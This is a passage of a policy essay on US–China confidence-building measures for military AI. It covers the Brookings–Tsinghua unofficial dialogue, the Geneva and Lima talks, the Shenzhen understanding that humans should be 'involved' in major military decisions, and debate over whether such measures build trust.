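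That makes the network useful preparation for reassurance between rivals, but a forum that includes China would have to provide the reassurance itself. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, suggests linking the institutes with the UN's scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 researchers that all 193 member states established. Through the panel, Chinese scientists could help decide what to measure. The panel would be less suited to rules for containing dangerous tests, because only the few governments with laboratories that run such tests could put the rules into effect. The United States and China could start on those rules themselves by each placing the same public model in a sealed copy of a hospital network and comparing which alarms went off.

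## Unofficial talks and the US–China statements on human control of military AI

American and Chinese experts have met unofficially since 2019 to discuss military uses of AI. By April 2024 they had agreed that a person, not an AI system, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed a similar principle that November. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported a broader understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi that people should be involved in any major military action. Neither pair of presidents defined the principle or provided a way to check compliance.

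### Memos, a glossary and war games

The unofficial talks grew out of a conference that Tsinghua University hosted in July 2019. After a session on AI, people from the Brookings Institution asked Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, whether the two sides could hold a dialogue on AI and national security. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), recalled this request in the Brookings webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). The teams met in Beijing that October and in Munich in February 2020, then moved online during the pandemic (Fu and Allen, *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, 2020). John Allen, a retired Marine general and then president of Brookings, led the American side. By January 2025 the teams had held eleven rounds.

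Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said its founders feared that two countries building military AI without talking would misread each other. The teams kept the talks private for the first few years so that participants would not feel they had to perform for an audience. Early on, each side wrote memos explaining how it thought AI systems could fail. An army that believes its rival does not understand the risks and will deploy unsafe systems has a reason to cut corners on safety too. Meserole thought the memos weakened that reason, though he gave no example of a military programme that slowed as a result.

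The participants also found that they lacked shared definitions. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that they compared the definitions each government's agencies had already published rather than trying to write common ones. Their glossary came out that August. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who worked on it, said that discussing a phrase such as "meaningful human control" showed the teams why they understood it differently. Xiao said the Chinese team was encouraged by the five main nuclear powers, which had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions.

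Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, designed war games for the dialogue. She began with simple hypothetical cases, some involving AI and nuclear weapons, and later had Americans and Chinese play on the same team. She wrote the scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had suffered an accident. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and she learned from their choices what each feared most. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity specialist, recalled that almost everyone kept stressing the need for human control.

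That is encouraging, but the design made agreement easier, because neither side wants an accident. The proposed rules looked less likely to hold in CNAS's simulated crisis over the Spratly Islands, where each side might gain by using drones to apply pressure.

### The talks in Geneva

In June 2023, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Washington would seek a global accord barring AI from authorizing a nuclear strike without a human in the decision, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. In November 2023, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Sullivan told PBS's *Amanpour and Company* that he and his Chinese counterpart had prepared the proposal for the two leaders.

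American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and exchanged views on AI risk but announced no commitments. The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. China sent officials from its foreign, science and industry ministries, its economic planning commission, its internet regulator and a Communist Party foreign affairs office, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024).

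Each government also used its summary of the talks to complain about the other. Washington said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and Beijing said it had objected to American "restrictions and pressure" (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), citing four attendees, reports that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Sullivan said Chinese officials naturally suspect that any American proposal to limit a capability is a trap.

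People who want the talks to succeed disagree about what went wrong. Ryan Hass, director of Brookings' China centre, calls the meeting "shambolic" in the institution's *From Geneva* (2026) and blames poor preparation, which left the two sides expecting different agendas. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, also writing for Brookings, blame a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials.

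Hass's explanation is more convincing. The White House's list includes three Chinese bodies with technical responsibilities, although it does not show how much their delegates knew about AI. The American team included the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls, so Chinese officials had a good opportunity to complain about them. Better preparation could have settled beforehand whether chips were on the agenda. By contrast, the American naval officers who met their Soviet counterparts in 1971 did so after months of official study.

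### One sentence in Lima

Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

Sullivan (2026) writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that this one sentence on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so accepting it would set China apart from Russia. A reporter in Lima reminded Sullivan that China had refused a few months earlier to sign a document from a meeting in Seoul containing the same idea. According to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan would not speculate about why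 Beijing had changed its position. He said that "you need to start somewhere", though he did not think anyone was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two accounts of the meeting. The first, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), includes the nuclear sentence but does not mention other military uses of AI. The second, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), is a spokesperson's account time-stamped about three and a half hours later. It adds a sentence on those other uses that closely matches the American one. Both governments therefore published both points, but Beijing gave the nuclear one more prominence.

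The presidents mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* describes a broader agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which also includes the sensors that detect an attack and the links that carry orders. Under the presidents' wording, an AI system could still interpret radar signals, estimate how many missiles were coming and recommend a response. Stanislav Petrov faced a similar problem in 1983, when a person still had control but the warning computer reported missiles that did not exist.

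The sentence also has no legal force. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's, because each already thought it wise to keep people in control. In their view, the governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Sullivan acknowledged in Lima that he had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry the agreement forward. The statement might still reassure officials who had wondered whether the other country wanted to automate its nuclear forces, but they could not check it. Sullivan later wrote that an algorithm's capabilities are much harder to establish than the number of missiles, which can be counted by their detectable signatures.

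### How much influence did the experts have?

Participants in the unofficial dialogue take some credit for the Lima statement. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who by then led the American team, said at the Brookings webinar that human control of nuclear launches was one of the things the participants had agreed on, and that the team was proud the presidents had endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helped fund the dialogue, went further and said the progress had come from the glossary.

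The experts agreed on the principle before the presidents announced it. The April 2024 Brookings article describes their common understanding that humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. But Sullivan had publicly set much the same goal ten months before the article, and in November 2023 experts told Breaking Defense that nuclear command could be a key point of agreement between Biden and Xi. Forrest's claim is even weaker, because the glossary appeared only in August 2024, after the governments had been negotiating for months.

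The dialogue was private, so its ideas may have reached officials long before anyone published them. If it made a difference, it was probably in Beijing, because the American government already wanted the statement. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* reports that China was reluctant. Chinese experts who had spent five years on the subject could have explained to their government why the statement was safe to accept. An article in China-US Focus says that unofficial talks laid "an important foundation" for the official ones. That is plausible, but a memo from Tsinghua to the foreign ministry or a Chinese official's account of the decision would be much better evidence than the participants' assessments.

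It is also unclear how much the Geneva meeting contributed. *China, US launch AI dialogue*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, says the meeting produced the Lima agreement. Sullivan wrote that the Geneva meeting had no significant results, though the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. The agreement more likely came from the separate, longer negotiation he describes.

### From "control" to "involved"

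Official talks on AI then stopped. Sullivan said he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue them, but it did not seem very interested. Interest revived in spring 2026 because Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at breaking into computer systems, alarmed both governments. Trump and Xi agreed in May to restart talks and in September to set up the AI incident channel.

They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent described their understanding on military AI in a CNBC interview. VOA reported that the understanding does not appear in any written statement released after the meeting. The table compares the wording at each stage.

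| Stage | Wording | Decisions covered | Form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unofficial dialogue, by April 2024 | Humans must "maintain control over and be responsible for the final decision" | Use of nuclear weapons | Brookings article |
| Geneva, May 2024 | No shared wording | None | Separate government statements |
| Lima, November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Use of nuclear weapons | Similar sentences in each government's account |
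| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Either all military decisions or only major ones | Bessent's spoken account |

The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than nuclear weapons, but how much more is unclear because Bessent described its scope in three different ways. He first mentioned "any military decisions", then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times. The first version might require a person to approve every shot from a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles. Under the last, a commander could launch an operation and let drones choose their own targets.

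"Involved" also requires less than "control". An officer who approves every recommendation without reading it is involved in the decision, but the machine has in effect made it. The experts had said that people must also be responsible for the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither pair of presidents repeated this requirement. For other weapons, the experts had agreed only on "appropriate human oversight or control", which is open to the same dispute.

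Trump said after the meeting that he and Xi both favoured safeguards "at least on a minimal basis". When a reporter asked what that meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz. Officials could still have defined "major military action" elsewhere, since the question was about safeguards in general and came before Bessent's interview, but neither government has said that they did.

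Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could rely on a machine's recommendations. The reported near-interception of a Chinese ship in the Middle East shows how this could happen. People were involved throughout, so if senior officials had missed the error in the AI-assisted report, the interception would still have met Bessent's standard. A better rule would require someone to check the evidence against a source independent of the AI system.

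### What a meeting must hand over

Unofficial experts are well placed to draft such a rule. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the dialogue, said on Brookings' podcast that people in government rarely have time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies. Governments can also deny any link to an unofficial draft, so the experts can explore ideas that a diplomat would find awkward to propose. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams could add "major military action" and "human involvement" to their glossary, with examples of what each includes. Governments might not adopt the definitions soon, but officials would have a text ready if a crisis made them want one, as they did with the nuclear accident guidelines after Chernobyl.

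Experts can also rehearse the rule in games. Liao said concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war were still lacking, and Schneider's games could supply some. Mixed teams could play the Middle East case twice, first with a rule that a person must be involved and then with a rule that the person must check independent evidence. If players caught the error more often under the second rule, governments would have a reason to prefer it. But professors in a conference room are under less pressure than officers on a ship, so the militaries should repeat the exercise with people who would be on duty.

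It is easier to exchange contacts at a meeting than to keep them useful. Meserole said that dinners and private conversations built relationships that helped the dialogue continue online during the pandemic. But those relationships belong to individuals, who change jobs. Meserole has since left Brookings to run the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body. A friendly professor may help to clarify a rumour, but a government needs an office that will respond regardless of who works there.

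The hardest task is finding officials to take responsibility for this work. The April 2024 Brookings article expected officials to "pick up the baton", and for a short time they did. But the administration whose officials led the American delegation in Geneva left office eight months later, and nobody in the next one took over their work. The Shenzhen understanding has a similar problem because Bessent, who announced it, is Treasury secretary and does not write the orders that tell officers when they may rely on AI. In 1972, by contrast, naval officers negotiated rules that their own ships would have to follow. The American and Chinese officers who met in November 2026 to discuss crisis communication would be well placed to take responsibility for the new understanding, since they already work on preventing accidental clashes.

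The owner would also need a suitable team. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that both delegations combine senior officials who can make commitments with technical experts who understand the systems. Their advice is sensible even if mismatched delegations were not the main problem in Geneva.

### Do CBMs build trust or replace limits?

Sceptics argue that CBMs follow good relations rather than cause them. Xiao's experience gives this some support. She said the unofficial talks became harder as sanctions increased and that tension between the two countries had limited their progress. After the Shenzhen summit, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that summit diplomacy was unlikely to substantively change the relationship. Even Shoker and colleagues, who favour CBMs for military AI, concede that states can revoke them in protest and will join only if they see the risks in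 the same way.

Edelman argues that the dialogue rests on "mutual interest" rather than mutual trust. The timing of the official talks supports him, since they resumed in 2026 during a dispute over chips, after a powerful new model had frightened both governments. The sentence on nuclear weapons did not depend on a shared view of AI's future either. Lu doubted that current methods would lead to AI as capable as a person across most tasks, while many Americans thought it was close, but both could agree that a machine should not start a nuclear war.

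None of this shows that CBMs create trust between governments. Xiao thought the dialogue had built understanding and trust among the several dozen experts involved, but she also described declining trust between their countries over the same five years. The stronger argument for CBMs is that they can work without trust, as when Russia continued to send missile launch notices during its war in Ukraine.

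Another objection is that CBMs take the place of real limits. Pakistan and the Non-Aligned Movement raised this concern at the UN over autonomous weapons. Americans also raise it when they argue about what talks with China should aim for. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, supports dialogue but wants it to lead to agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development and place "modest constraints" on American systems. MacCarthy and Schonander would rule out negotiation and say the parties should not aim at "a binding treaty, or even shared norms".

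If governments followed their advice, critics would have good reason to worry, because the two countries would not discuss limits in their only official forum on AI. But there is little evidence so far that CBMs have displaced a treaty. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. A modest arrangement cannot displace a negotiation that neither government is prepared to begin. The danger would be greater if either government later cited the Shenzhen understanding as a reason to refuse a binding rule on autonomous weapons.

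Critics also expect political disputes to return once officials have to set thresholds. Paul Triolo, the industry analyst, thinks the two governments could define red lines for matters such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander consider this too ambitious for now. Yet the Geneva talks became political even though officials were not discussing any thresholds. The Lima sentence was negotiated word by word, which suggests that a narrow text may sometimes avoid political disputes better than an open exchange of views. But that sentence was unusually easy to accept because neither country wanted to give up control of its nuclear weapons. A definition of "major military action" might restrict systems that both armed forces want to use.

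Defenders say that small arrangements also make later talks possible. Sullivan called the Lima agreement "a breaking of the seal", but no official talks on AI followed for more than a year, and alarm over Mythos explains their return better than the 2024 statement does. The Helsinki measures of 1975 are a better example, since the same states made them much stricter at Stockholm in 1986. But Mikhail Gorbachev had become the Soviet leader by then, so better relations may partly explain that success.

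The argument that confidence-building measures save time is stronger. In 2001 the United States could reassure Russia about its military alert because the nuclear risk reduction centres were already operating. Washington and Beijing needed more than a year to agree on one sentence about nuclear weapons, and they would not have that long after an autonomous system fired on a ship. They could agree now on which officer may order such a system to stop and how the officer would tell the other side about the order.
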